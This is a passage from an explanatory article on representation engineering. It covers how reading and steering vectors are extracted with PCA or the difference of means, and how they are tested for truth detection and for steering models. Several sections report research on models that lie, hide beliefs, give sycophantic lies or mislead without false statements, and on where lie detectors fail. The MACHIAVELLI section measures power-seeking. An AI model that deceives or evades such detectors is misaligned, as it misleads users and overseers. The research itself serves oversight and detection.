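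bamdad reports a further problem that arises when two directions have similar variances. The library let scikit-learn choose an approximate, randomised calculation without fixing the random seed, so the same data gave a different vector on each run. For strong concepts the variation was too small to notice, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. In the example above, the two axes tie at *u* = 1.25, where every direction has the same variance and even an exact calculation has no unique answer. An exact calculation does at least give the same result each time, and bamdad proposed switching to one.

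### When another feature varies more

In their question-answering tests, Zou and colleagues gave LAT only as many examples as they put in a few-shot prompt (a prompt with some solved examples). Each run used between 3 and 25 examples, while an activation contains thousands of numbers. A few runs failed because of a superficial feature. Zou and colleagues attribute these failures to the imbalance and expect better methods to reduce the problem.

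Misleading coincidences are common in small samples. Suppose we draw five random pairs in which one text is happier than the other, and length is unrelated to happiness. The chance that the longer text is happier in all five pairs, or in none, is 1 in 16. With four unrelated features, the chance that at least one matches happiness this consistently, in either direction, is 23%. Both the difference of means and PCA would mix such a feature into the happiness vector. More pairs make these coincidences rare, but they don't help PCA when an unrelated feature varies more than the concept across the whole population.

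Farquhar and colleagues deliberately created this situation by adding "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews. The model still represented the sentiment that PCA missed, since a plot of the first three components showed the reviews grouped clearly by added word and less clearly by sentiment. A researcher could look for the concept among the later components, but would need labels to recognise it, and with labels could take the difference of means instead.

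The experiment also shows that subtracting the activations of matched texts removes only influences that affect both equally. If the added word had shifted both activations in a pair equally, subtraction would have removed its effect, so the difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions must have depended on which word followed.

In a subtler experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the character Alice a general attitude instead of an opinion on each text. Every prompt included the same description of her, and the task was to classify texts by topic. They trained the classifier of Burns and colleagues on this data repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. In almost half of the runs, the classifier learned Alice's opinion on texts about companies, but it did relatively well on other texts. A plot of the principal components showed a sharper split between companies and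 other topics than with ordinary prompts. A distracting feature can therefore come from a prompt's meaning, where it is harder to spot than a repeated word.

Replacing PCA with another unsupervised method is unlikely to solve this. Clustering the activations into two groups also recovered the added words. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the consistency requirement that Burns and colleagues place on their classifier, even though that requirement seems more specific to truth. For example, a classifier can assign probability 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when a question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its probabilities always add up to 1 and it is never uncertain, so it gets a perfect training score regardless of which answer is true. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, but the experiments show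 that it can.

In LAT, the labelled examples used to choose the sign and layer offer some protection, because a vector that follows something like the added words should do no better than chance on them. This would reveal a complete failure of the "Banana" kind, but not a vector that follows a feature correlated with the concept in the labelled examples too, such as length if happy texts were always longer.

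### The difference of means

The difference of means uses labels, so it does not require the concept to be the largest source of variation in the activations. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a network that generates particle-physics data, describes the difference of means as the most common way to build a steering vector in language models. PCA is still in use and is the default in *Dialz* (2025), a Python toolkit for steering vectors that also offers the difference of means.

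Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare the two in theory and in experiments. They ask which fixed vector *v*, added to each activation without the desired behaviour, brings it closest to its partner with the behaviour. The quantity to minimise is the average of

‖*h*⁺ − *h*⁻ − *v*‖²

For any dataset, the average of the differences between activations is the vector that minimises squared error. This result is only about distances between activations, so it doesn't prove that the vector is the best one for changing a model's behaviour or detecting a concept.

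Im and Li also consider an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector, but PCA finds no first component because identical differences have no variance. This objection applies to differences taken in a fixed order, as they are in Im and Li's formula for LAT, which leaves out the alternating sign. With that sign, half of the differences equal the vector and half equal its opposite, so PCA recovers the vector's direction exactly.

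Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13. They tested it with two-option questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction from humans) and seeking wealth, and used separate questions to choose each vector's strength. The difference of means gave the best results for all seven behaviours. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. A good vector should raise this probability when added and lower it when subtracted.

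| Behaviour | Means: added | Means: subtracted | PCA: added | PCA: subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.5 | 23.3 | 64.5 | 63.0 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 24.3 | 64.3 | 51.5 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 32.6 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 28.2 | 53.7 | 44.2 |

For refusal, adding the PCA vector gave almost the same result as subtracting it, so the vector hardly affected the model. This may be partly because the vector was too short. The PCA vectors had length 1, while the difference of means kept its natural length, and Im and Li multiplied each by at most 3. If activations at that layer are much longer than 3, a PCA vector would have little effect whatever its direction. Im and Li also tested PCA on the activations themselves, rather than on their differences. On all seven behaviours, adding this vector gave results within half a point of those from adding the PCA vector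 computed from differences, as one would expect if neither had much effect.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Im and Li plotted the activations for corrigibility and found that the two kinds of answer differed in a direction almost at right angles to the PCA vector. Centring could have caused this if their code followed their formula. The answer letters could also have caused it. Each pair contained the same question followed by different letters, and if the desired answer was sometimes "A" and sometimes "B", the differences would also vary by letter. Alternating the order would not remove that variation. The experiment is therefore good evidence against PCA on differences in a fixed order, but weaker evidence against the procedure Zou and colleagues describe.

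The difference of means did less well in other tests. When GPT-4 rated the model's free-form answers, a vector from a trained classifier scored higher on three of the seven behaviours. On multiple-choice questions where the model already preferred the desired answer, adding the difference-of-means vector lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points. Im and Li attribute this drop to how the vector is built, since it is meant to move activations that lack the behaviour and may move those that already have it somewhere unhelpful.

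A few pairs with unusually large differences can also distort the average. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) proposes SAND, which scales each positive-minus-negative difference to length 1 before adding them up. The method is derived from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. If the scaled differences follow this distribution, their sum points in the most likely direction of the concept. Suppose two pairs differ by (2, 0) and a third by (0, 20). The plain average is 79 degrees away from the horizontal axis, but SAND's vector, (1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1), is only 27 degrees away. A second version adjusts how length is measured to account for the spread of the model's token embeddings. The paper reports better results than earlier methods for monitoring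 and steering LLaMA models. Unlike PCA, SAND requires the researcher to know which member of each pair has the concept.

Even an accurate difference of means may not be the best direction for telling two groups apart, because it ignores the scatter. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* contrasts it with Fisher's criterion, a statistical method from 1936 for finding a direction along which the averages are far apart and each group is compact. In the earlier example with correlated scatter, Fisher's direction is proportional to (1, −0.3). It sorts 99% of the texts correctly, compared with 98% for the difference of means and 83% for PCA. But Fisher's method requires estimating the whole matrix *S*. For activations of 1,600 numbers, *S* has about 1.3 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from the few dozen pairs that LAT typically uses.

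## Detecting a concept in new text

To detect a concept in a new text, a researcher scores the text with the reading vector. The score has no units and no natural zero, so a researcher can interpret it only by comparing it with another text's score or a threshold.

### Scoring an answer step by step

In MC1, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, each question has several possible answers and only one is correct. Suppose a question asks what happens to people who often crack their knuckles, and there are three answers to choose from. For each answer, the researcher:

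1. puts the question and that answer into the template used for extraction, which ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is";
2. runs the model on the whole prompt;
3. records the activation at the last token, in the layer chosen beforehand;
4. normalises it with the values saved from the extraction;
5. takes its dot product with the reading vector.

LAT selects the answer with the highest score. The table uses made-up activations of two numbers each, with a reading vector of (0.8, 0.6) and a saved average of (0.5, 0).

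| Answer | Activation | Minus saved average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | (7, 4) | (6.5, 4) | 7.6 |
| They get arthritis | (5, 0) | (4.5, 0) | 3.6 |
| Their fingers stop growing | (0, 2) | (−0.5, 2) | 0.8 |

LAT picks the first answer, which is correct. Subtracting the saved average lowers every score by 0.4, so it doesn't affect the order.

To judge a single text, the researcher needs a threshold. Zero would be a poor one here because all three answers score above it. Subtracting the saved average doesn't centre the scores of new texts, because it is an average of differences between paired activations, which roughly cancel out when the order within each pair is random. A threshold of 5 would work for this question, but a question on another topic might shift all its answers up or down. Setting a threshold therefore requires labelled examples that resemble the texts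 to be scored. Comparing two answers to the same question is easier, because anything that affects both equally cancels out. Most of the 2023 results come from such comparisons.

### The results from 2023

Zou and colleagues compared LAT with two other ways of answering TruthfulQA. Standard scoring picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The direct rating described earlier gives its seven possible phrases evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, then averages those values, weighted by the probability of each phrase. If the model splits its probability evenly between the two highest-valued phrases, the rating is (⅔ + 1) / 2, or about 0.83.

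The table shows accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-2-Chat. The last three rows show LAT's accuracy with each of its three sources of stimuli, averaged over 15 runs.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT: science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT: model-written | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
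| LAT: sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

LAT's averages are far above those of standard scoring, but its lead over the rating prompt depends on the model. The lead is 23 to 27 points for the 7B model, 7 to 11 for the 70B model, and at most 4 for the 13B model. On the 13B model, the vector from science questions did slightly worse than the rating prompt, though by much less than its standard deviation of 4.6 points. In the two larger models, most of the improvement over standard scoring came from asking about truthfulness rather than from reading the activations.

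On five other question-answering tests, Zou and colleagues compared LAT with few-shot prompting, using the same number of examples for both. These are averages over three sizes of LLaMA-2:

| Test | Few-shot prompt | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 48.4 | 59.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9 | 65.7 |
| RACE | 49.5 | 60.3 |

LAT has the higher average on every test, but it fell behind in two of the fifteen individual comparisons, by 0.3 points for the 7B model on RACE and by 3.4 for the 70B model on CommonsenseQA. Each test had its own vector, extracted from that test's examples with a template about correctness or plausibility. The results therefore show that LAT can find a useful direction for each test, not that one direction for truth works on all of them. The vector extracted from science questions and tested on TruthfulQA is better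 evidence of transfer. It had the lowest average of the three sources, but still beat standard scoring by 24.5 points.

LAT also did better than Contrast-Consistent Search, the method of Burns and colleagues, averaging 82% against 69% on six tasks with DeBERTa, an encoder model. The lead ranged from 2 points on QNLI, a question-answering task, to 29 on COPA, a test of plausible causes and effects. Zou and colleagues took the Contrast-Consistent Search figures from Burns and colleagues' 2022 paper and gave LAT new prompts that name a quality such as plausibility, then read the activation at that word. The prompts and the choice of token are the more likely explanation for the lead. PCA itself probably isn't the reason, since Burns and colleagues found it about as accurate as their own method when both used the same prompts.

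For concepts other than truth, LAT's accuracy was 92.6% for probability, 90.7% for risk, 85.0% for morality, 81.0% for utility and 72.5% for power. The probability and risk tests asked which of two events ranked higher, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 generated these pairs on request, which may have made the contrasts unusually clear. High accuracy also doesn't mean that the activations contain more information than the model's answers do. On the Utility task without a misleading hint, direct rating by the 7B and 70B models was slightly more accurate than LAT at the last token.

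Zou and colleagues also tested whether the vectors for probability, utility and risk are consistent with one another. Risk is the expected size of a loss, so one can calculate it from the probability and utility of each possible outcome. The researchers had a larger model write five likely consequences of an action, scored each with the probability and utility vectors, and combined the scores into an estimate of risk. After a logarithmic transformation, this estimate rose roughly in line with the score from the separate risk vector, most clearly in the earlier layers. This correlation would be expected if the three vectors represent the concepts they are named after, but it could also occur if the utility and risk vectors both respond to alarming language.

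### Does the model know the answer?

Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. Since LAT often finds the correct answer when standard scoring doesn't, they conclude that the model's low scores under standard scoring come largely from dishonesty. They say the model "knowingly" gives answers that conflict with its internal concept of truth.

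"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" treats a gap between two scores as a gap between what a model believes and what it asserts. A simpler explanation is that standard scoring measures how probable a sentence is as text, and a popular misconception can be very probable text even for a model that would call it false if asked. The 70B model's accuracy almost doubled, from 29.9% to 59.2%, when the prompt asked for a rating. A model that was hiding what it knew would presumably have given the misconceptions high ratings too.

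The accuracy figures also measure agreement with the correct answers, not with the model's beliefs. If a model had a false belief, a perfect detector of its beliefs would choose the false answer and be marked wrong. Using labels to set the vector's sign and layer creates the same problem, because it favours whatever best predicts the truth as the researchers know it. And a vector that correlates with truth on one set of texts may not do so on another.

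### The dispute over negation

Negating the test sentences is a simple way to check whether a detector tracks truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth detector, a small neural network trained on labelled activations, for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. When they trained the detector on other topics, it classified statements about science with 81–83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53–60%. They concluded that the detector had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not in general.

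Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation and a partial fix. They model the activation of a statement as

*h* ≈ *μ* + *τg* + *τpq*

where *μ* is the average activation for the topic, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is a general truth direction. The vector *q* also separates true from false, but reverses when the sentence contains "not".

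We can use this model to see how a detector might do worse than chance. For positive statements, the average difference between true and false is 2(*g* + *q*), so a detector trained only on them finds a direction close to *g* + *q*. For negated statements the difference is 2(*g* − *q*). Scored along *g* + *q*, the gap between true and false negated statements is

2(*g* + *q*) · (*g* − *q*) = 2(‖*g*‖² − ‖*q*‖²)

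If *q* is as long as *g*, the detector can't separate true and false statements. If *q* is longer, false statements score higher than true ones. Levinstein and Herrmann tested a nonlinear detector, but the same reversal could explain its results.

The remedy is to train on positive and negated statements together, with labels for both truth and negation. In LLaMA3-8B, scores along *g* then separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bürger and colleagues also tested their detector on 26 role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, each with and without an incentive to lie. The detector classified the replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the difference of means and 79% for a linear probe. These figures cover only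 the 104 of 208 replies that one of the researchers judged to be clear lies or clear truths.

They used labels to average the true and the false statements on each topic, then ran PCA on the averages. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with *g*, and the second had 0.97 with *q*. In the raw activations, these two components explained only about 10% of the variance. PCA on unlabelled statements could therefore easily pick up something other than truth, unless LAT's question or its pairing of texts makes truth more prominent.

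Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the model rather than the detector. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, so a probe could pass and still be useless as a detector.

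Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a stricter standard in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They list four conditions that a representation should meet to count as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. LAT's benchmark results are mainly evidence of accuracy. Researchers can test coherence with negated statements and uniformity with transfer between topics. To establish use, they need to change the activations and see whether the model relies on them.

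### Other wordings and other lies

Later tests have found more cases in which truth directions don't transfer, nearly all with trained probes or differences of means instead of PCA. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several tasks and found that probes worked on each other's tasks only when they pointed in similar directions, which most pairs did not. It calls these pairs nearly orthogonal, although its cut-off is a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations ending in a lie but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier.

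A concept vector can fail to detect its concept when only the wording of the text changes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction on paraphrased TruthfulQA questions. The direction's AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether the paraphrase replaced words, changed the sentence structure or was produced by translating the question into another language and back. Fine-tuning the models on wrong answers may have tied the direction more closely to particular phrases than in an ordinary model, but the result is still a reason to test any concept vector on paraphrases.

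Asking the model to assess truth may help probes transfer to new kinds of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one kind of arithmetic statement transferred only weakly to statements of fact, but the average AUROC rose to 0.96 when the prompts included an instruction to assess truth. This supports the idea behind LAT's template. Even with the instruction, the directions did not work on harder tasks, because the activations for true and false statements overlapped too much.

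Training on a wider range of examples also helps. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B also worked on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies. Probes trained on all the types together did well on every type. So a general truth direction may exist even when a narrow set of examples doesn't reveal it. This puts LAT at a disadvantage, because its stimulus sets are small.

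The direction can also change inside the model. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the difference of means between true and false statements at each layer, once with the model instructed to be honest and once with it instructed to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and were almost opposite in the later ones. The same happened when the prompt told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion. A vector extracted from a late layer under honest conditions could therefore score false statements higher than true ones when the model is lying.

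These results give some support to the claim that a model can represent the truth internally while giving a false answer, since the lying model at first represented the facts much as the honest one did. But when the model was wrong because it hadn't learned the answer, its representations of true and false statements were less clearly separated and formed curves in the later layers. A TruthfulQA score doesn't distinguish between these two cases when a model repeats a misconception.

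The hardest problem is finding lies for which anyone can establish what the model believed. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide beliefs and verified those beliefs in their written reasoning. The study's two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were simply prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on truths), partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that show up in reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false, so even a perfect truth detector would miss some deception.

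Asking the model remains a strong alternative. In 2025, Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies they had been fine-tuned to tell. The average AUROC was 0.82. Its best method, which asked a model fine-tuned for honesty to do the classification, reached 0.88.

### Measuring the subject of a text

Many uses of detection don't depend on what the model believes. For example, an analyst may only want to know which sentences in a company report are about the environment. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this kind of detection on financial texts, with 2,000 human-labelled sentences each for environmental, social and governance (ESG) content. It used four open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

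The study's concept vectors come from the Recursive Feature Machine, not PCA. This supervised algorithm trains a non-linear predictor on labelled activations and finds the directions in which small changes affect its predictions most. The study therefore tests scoring text with concept vectors in general, and provides only indirect evidence about LAT.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three rows use Llama-3.1-8B.

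| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's yes-or-no answer | 86.4 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| Strongest concept vector | 89.4 | 85.2 | 84.2 |
| Linear probe | 94.5 | 92.1 | 86.0 |
| Classifier on words and word pairs | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

The probe and the word classifier had more training data than the concept vector. When trained on the same 1,000 sentences, the probe was still more accurate than the concept vector for every model and subject, by 4.3 points on average. It also beat the model's own answer every time, by 6.1 points on average. The concept vector beat the model's answer in nine of the twelve comparisons, and the three exceptions were all with Qwen-3-8B. A probe is probably the better choice for anyone who has labels and only wants to detect a subject. With 250 labels, it matched or beat the concept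 vector trained on 1,000 labels in nine of the twelve cases.

The word classifier, which doesn't use a language model, beat Llama's concept vector on social and governance content. Much of what these detectors pick up may therefore be vocabulary, which is fine for sorting company reports but would be a serious weakness in a detector for deception.

Hazenoot and colleagues also varied the prompt text around each governance sentence. Across seven versions, accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points for the concept vectors and by 3 to 5 for probes that read the last token. Prompts that defined the concept gave much higher accuracy than the bare sentence or a short question. The prompt therefore matters more for a concept vector than for a trained probe, even when the vector comes from labelled data.

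LAT prompts the model for the *amount* of a concept, but a detector can sort texts into two groups without measuring amounts. To test whether the scores track amount, Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with different numbers of sentences about the concept and checked how well the scores ranked them. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.82 to 0.93 for probes applied to the average activation of all tokens and 0.41 to 0.83 for the average score of the top five concept vectors. Counting relevant sentences is a crude measure of amount, since one sentence can express a concept more strongly than another, but the dataset has no human ratings of degree that would allow a better test.

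## Steering a model with the vector

Steering changes a model's activations during a forward pass, so every later layer computes from the changed values. A researcher might use it to make a model more honest, or less inclined to seek power, without retraining it. If adding the vector changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, that is evidence that the model uses the direction. Detection can't provide this causal evidence because it only reads the activations.

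### Three operations

Zou and colleagues change activations in three ways. Let *h* be an activation, *v* the concept vector and *α* the strength, a positive number that the researcher chooses.

Addition or subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, whatever the text:

*h*′ = *h* ± *αv*

Amplification pushes an activation further towards the end of the line it is already on. The sign is +1 if the activation's score along *v* is positive and −1 if it is negative:

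*h*′ = *h* + *α* sign(*h* · *v*) *v*

Projection removes the part of the activation that lies along *v*, which leaves a score of zero:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²] *v*

The table applies each operation to two activations, with *v* = (0.8, 0.6) and a strength of 2.

| Operation | Starting from (3, 1), score 3 | Starting from (−3, −1), score −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Add | (4.6, 2.2), score 5 | (−1.4, 0.2), score −1 |
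| Subtract | (1.4, −0.2), score 1 | (−4.6, −2.2), score −5 |
| Amplify | (4.6, 2.2), score 5 | (−4.6, −2.2), score −5 |
| Project out | (0.6, −0.8), score 0 | (−0.6, 0.8), score 0 |

Amplification and projection treat zero as the neutral point, but a concept score has no natural zero. If honest replies scored about 10 and dishonest ones about 6, amplification would raise both scores, and projection would move both to 0, which is further towards the dishonest end than a typical dishonest reply. Measuring scores from the midpoint, 8, would fix this. Addition and subtraction avoid the problem because they don't depend on the score.

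Zou and colleagues demonstrate addition and subtraction with their honesty vector. When they asked a model for a fact about the world, it said the highest mountain was Mount Everest. After they subtracted the vector, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the vector to a model told to lie made it answer correctly. These are single examples, so the TruthfulQA results below give a better idea of the effect's size.

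### Strength and layer

The effect of a given strength depends on the length of the activation. If *v* has length 1, adding 3*v* to an activation of length 5 at a right angle to *v* turns the activation by 31 degrees. With an activation of length 50, the turn is only 3 degrees. Activation lengths differ across models and layers, so a strength that works in one model or layer may do nothing in another, or may ruin the text.

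The effects of steering at several layers also add up, because each layer passes an added vector on to the next. Adding 2*v* after each of three layers raises the final score by 6, ignoring any changes in what the layers in between compute.

There is no formula for the right strength, so researchers try several. When Zou and colleagues asked chatbots to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the chatbots often wrote about a black woman. As they increased the strength of a fairness control in LLaMA-2-Chat, the shares of women and men levelled off at 50% each, and mentions of black women fell and then levelled off.

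Researchers usually choose the layer by trial as well. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer of two chat models. In each model, the best layer was much the same for many behaviours, so they used layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat throughout. Both layers are near the middle of their models.

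People who run open-weight models on their own computers often call these directions control vectors. With a library such as *repeng*, a user writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as to act like a very happy person and to act like a very sad one. The library computes one vector per layer, normally with PCA, and saves the vectors in a small file. The user sets their strength each time the model runs, and a negative strength produces the opposite effect. Adding a vector takes very little computation. But the file is only useful for the model it came from, or a closely related one, because the same numbers mean something else in another model.

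### The contrast vector and LoRRA

A reading vector pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues suspected this limits its effect, so they also tested two methods that adapt to the input.

The first computes a new vector for each input, which they call a contrast vector. They run the input through the model twice, once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". At each chosen layer, the contrast vector is the difference between the two activations:

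*c*(*x*) = *h*(*x*, truthful) − *h*(*x*, untruthful)

The researchers take the difference between the model's activations under the two instructions and add a multiple of it while the model processes the input without either instruction. This requires no stimulus set or PCA. Changing an early layer alters the activations at all later layers, so contrast vectors computed in advance would no longer fit them. The researchers therefore start with the earliest layer and make each change before computing the next contrast vector. In the 7B model, they add a quarter of the contrast vector at every third layer from layer 8 onwards.

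The second method, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), trains the change into the model. It builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries. LoRA leaves the matrix alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 × 8 and one of 8 × 4,096, which together have only 65,536 entries to train. Training usually adjusts these entries to make certain replies more likely. LoRRA adjusts them so that the activations move to a target:

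target = *h* + *αc* + *βv*

Here *h* is the original model's activation, *c* is the contrast vector for that training example and *v* is an optional reading vector. Training minimises the distance between the adapted model's activations and the target at every token of the reply. Afterwards, the researcher can merge the two thin matrices into the original weights, so running the steered model takes no more computation than running the original. Training took only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each.

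Zou and colleagues tested these methods on TruthfulQA with standard probability-based scoring. They extracted the reading vector from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies unrelated to the test. They also included a version of Turner and colleagues' activation addition method that uses the difference between the two instructions at the last token. The table shows percentage accuracy for LLaMA-2-Chat.

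| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The contrast vector improved accuracy by 17 to 18 points, but it took more than three times the usual computation because the model also has to process every input with each of the two instructions. LoRRA achieved about two-thirds of that improvement with almost no extra computation at run time.

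The reading vector raised accuracy much less, by 3.1 points in the 7B model, only 0.4 more than activation addition, and by 6.5 points in the 13B model. It is the only method in the table that tests LAT, because the contrast vector doesn't use PCA and the team set *β* to 0 for LoRRA, which removes the reading vector from the target. As a detector on the same questions, LAT chose the right answer 55–59% of the time with the 7B model. The detector's vectors came from a different template, but its accuracy was still much higher than that of the model steered with the reading vector. Most of the information LAT could read in the activations was not reflected in the steered model's answers.

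Steering also worked better than prompting in one of these results. Zou and colleagues report that telling the model to be truthful did not improve its accuracy under standard scoring. The contrast vector is built from much the same instruction, so it may work by amplifying an effect that is too weak on its own. It also pushes the model away from the effect of an instruction to be untruthful, which telling the model to be truthful may not do.

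LoRRA also changed how models behaved in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that records power-seeking and immoral actions. The figures are averages over 30 games, and lower power and immorality scores are better.

| Model and steering | Game reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B, none | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, away from them | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
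| 13B, towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, none | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, away from them | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering away from bad behaviour lowered both scores by about 4 to 7 points without reducing the reward much. Steering towards it had a clear effect on immorality in the 7B model, but the changes in the 13B model were so small that they could be due to chance.

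### Why a good detector can steer badly

Zou and colleagues compared ways of finding a vector in an experiment on utility, using LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and pairs of more and less pleasant scenarios. They made five vectors:

- the first principal component of unlabelled activations;
- the difference between the centres of two clusters, which the K-means algorithm finds without labels;
- the difference of means;
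- the weights of a logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe;
- the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate".

The researchers tested each vector in three ways. First, they measured how well its scores identified the more pleasant scenario. Second, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one twice for 40 tokens, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier then checked whether the continuation with the vector added was more positive. Third, they projected the vector out of the activations and measured how far accuracy dropped. A large drop suggests that the model relies on the direction to judge how pleasant a scenario is.

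Logistic regression detected utility best, but steering with its vector had little or no effect on the model's text. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector detected and steered well, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so the model could apparently judge the scenarios without it. PCA and K-means did well on all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall. These results are good evidence for PCA, but they cover only one concept in one model, and a sentiment classifier measures a text's tone, which may differ from how good the outcome it describes is.

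The direction that best detects a concept can be a poor choice for steering. Suppose a concept raises the first number of an activation by 2 and leaves the second alone, while random noise shifts both numbers equally. An activation is then (2 + *n*, *n*) with the concept and (*n*, *n*) without it. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise and gives 2 with the concept and 0 without it, so the perfect detector points along (0.71, −0.71). But adding two units of this vector to (*n*, *n*) gives about (*n* + 1.4, *n* − 1.4). No text produces an activation like this, because the concept never lowers the second number. The difference of means is (2, 0), and adding it to (*n*, *n*) gives (2 + *n*, *n*), which is what the model would have computed with the concept present.

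Logistic regression finds the first of these directions because its training only rewards telling the two groups apart. It may also fail because activations can contain information that later layers never use. A probe will pick up such information if it helps with classification, even though changing it would not affect the output.

### AxBench

The utility experiment covered a single concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, for both detection and steering. The tests used two layers from each of two open-weight Google models, the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

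Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labelled data, to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, in a very large dictionary. Another language model then labels each feature based on the texts in which it is active. One such label is "Golden Gate Bridge".

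For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that bring in the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies. The vectors were extracted from these 144 texts. The test set for detection also contained harder negative examples, which use a related word in another sense. For example, if the concept were river banks, a harder negative example could be a text about savings banks.

The team gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and added the vector at 14 different strengths. They scaled each strength by the vector's highest score on any text in the detection data, to account for differences in length between activations. They used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to test it. A language model then graded each reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is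 the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a reply with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one with grades of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A reply that only repeats the word "bridge" therefore scores 0, even though it includes the concept.

The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
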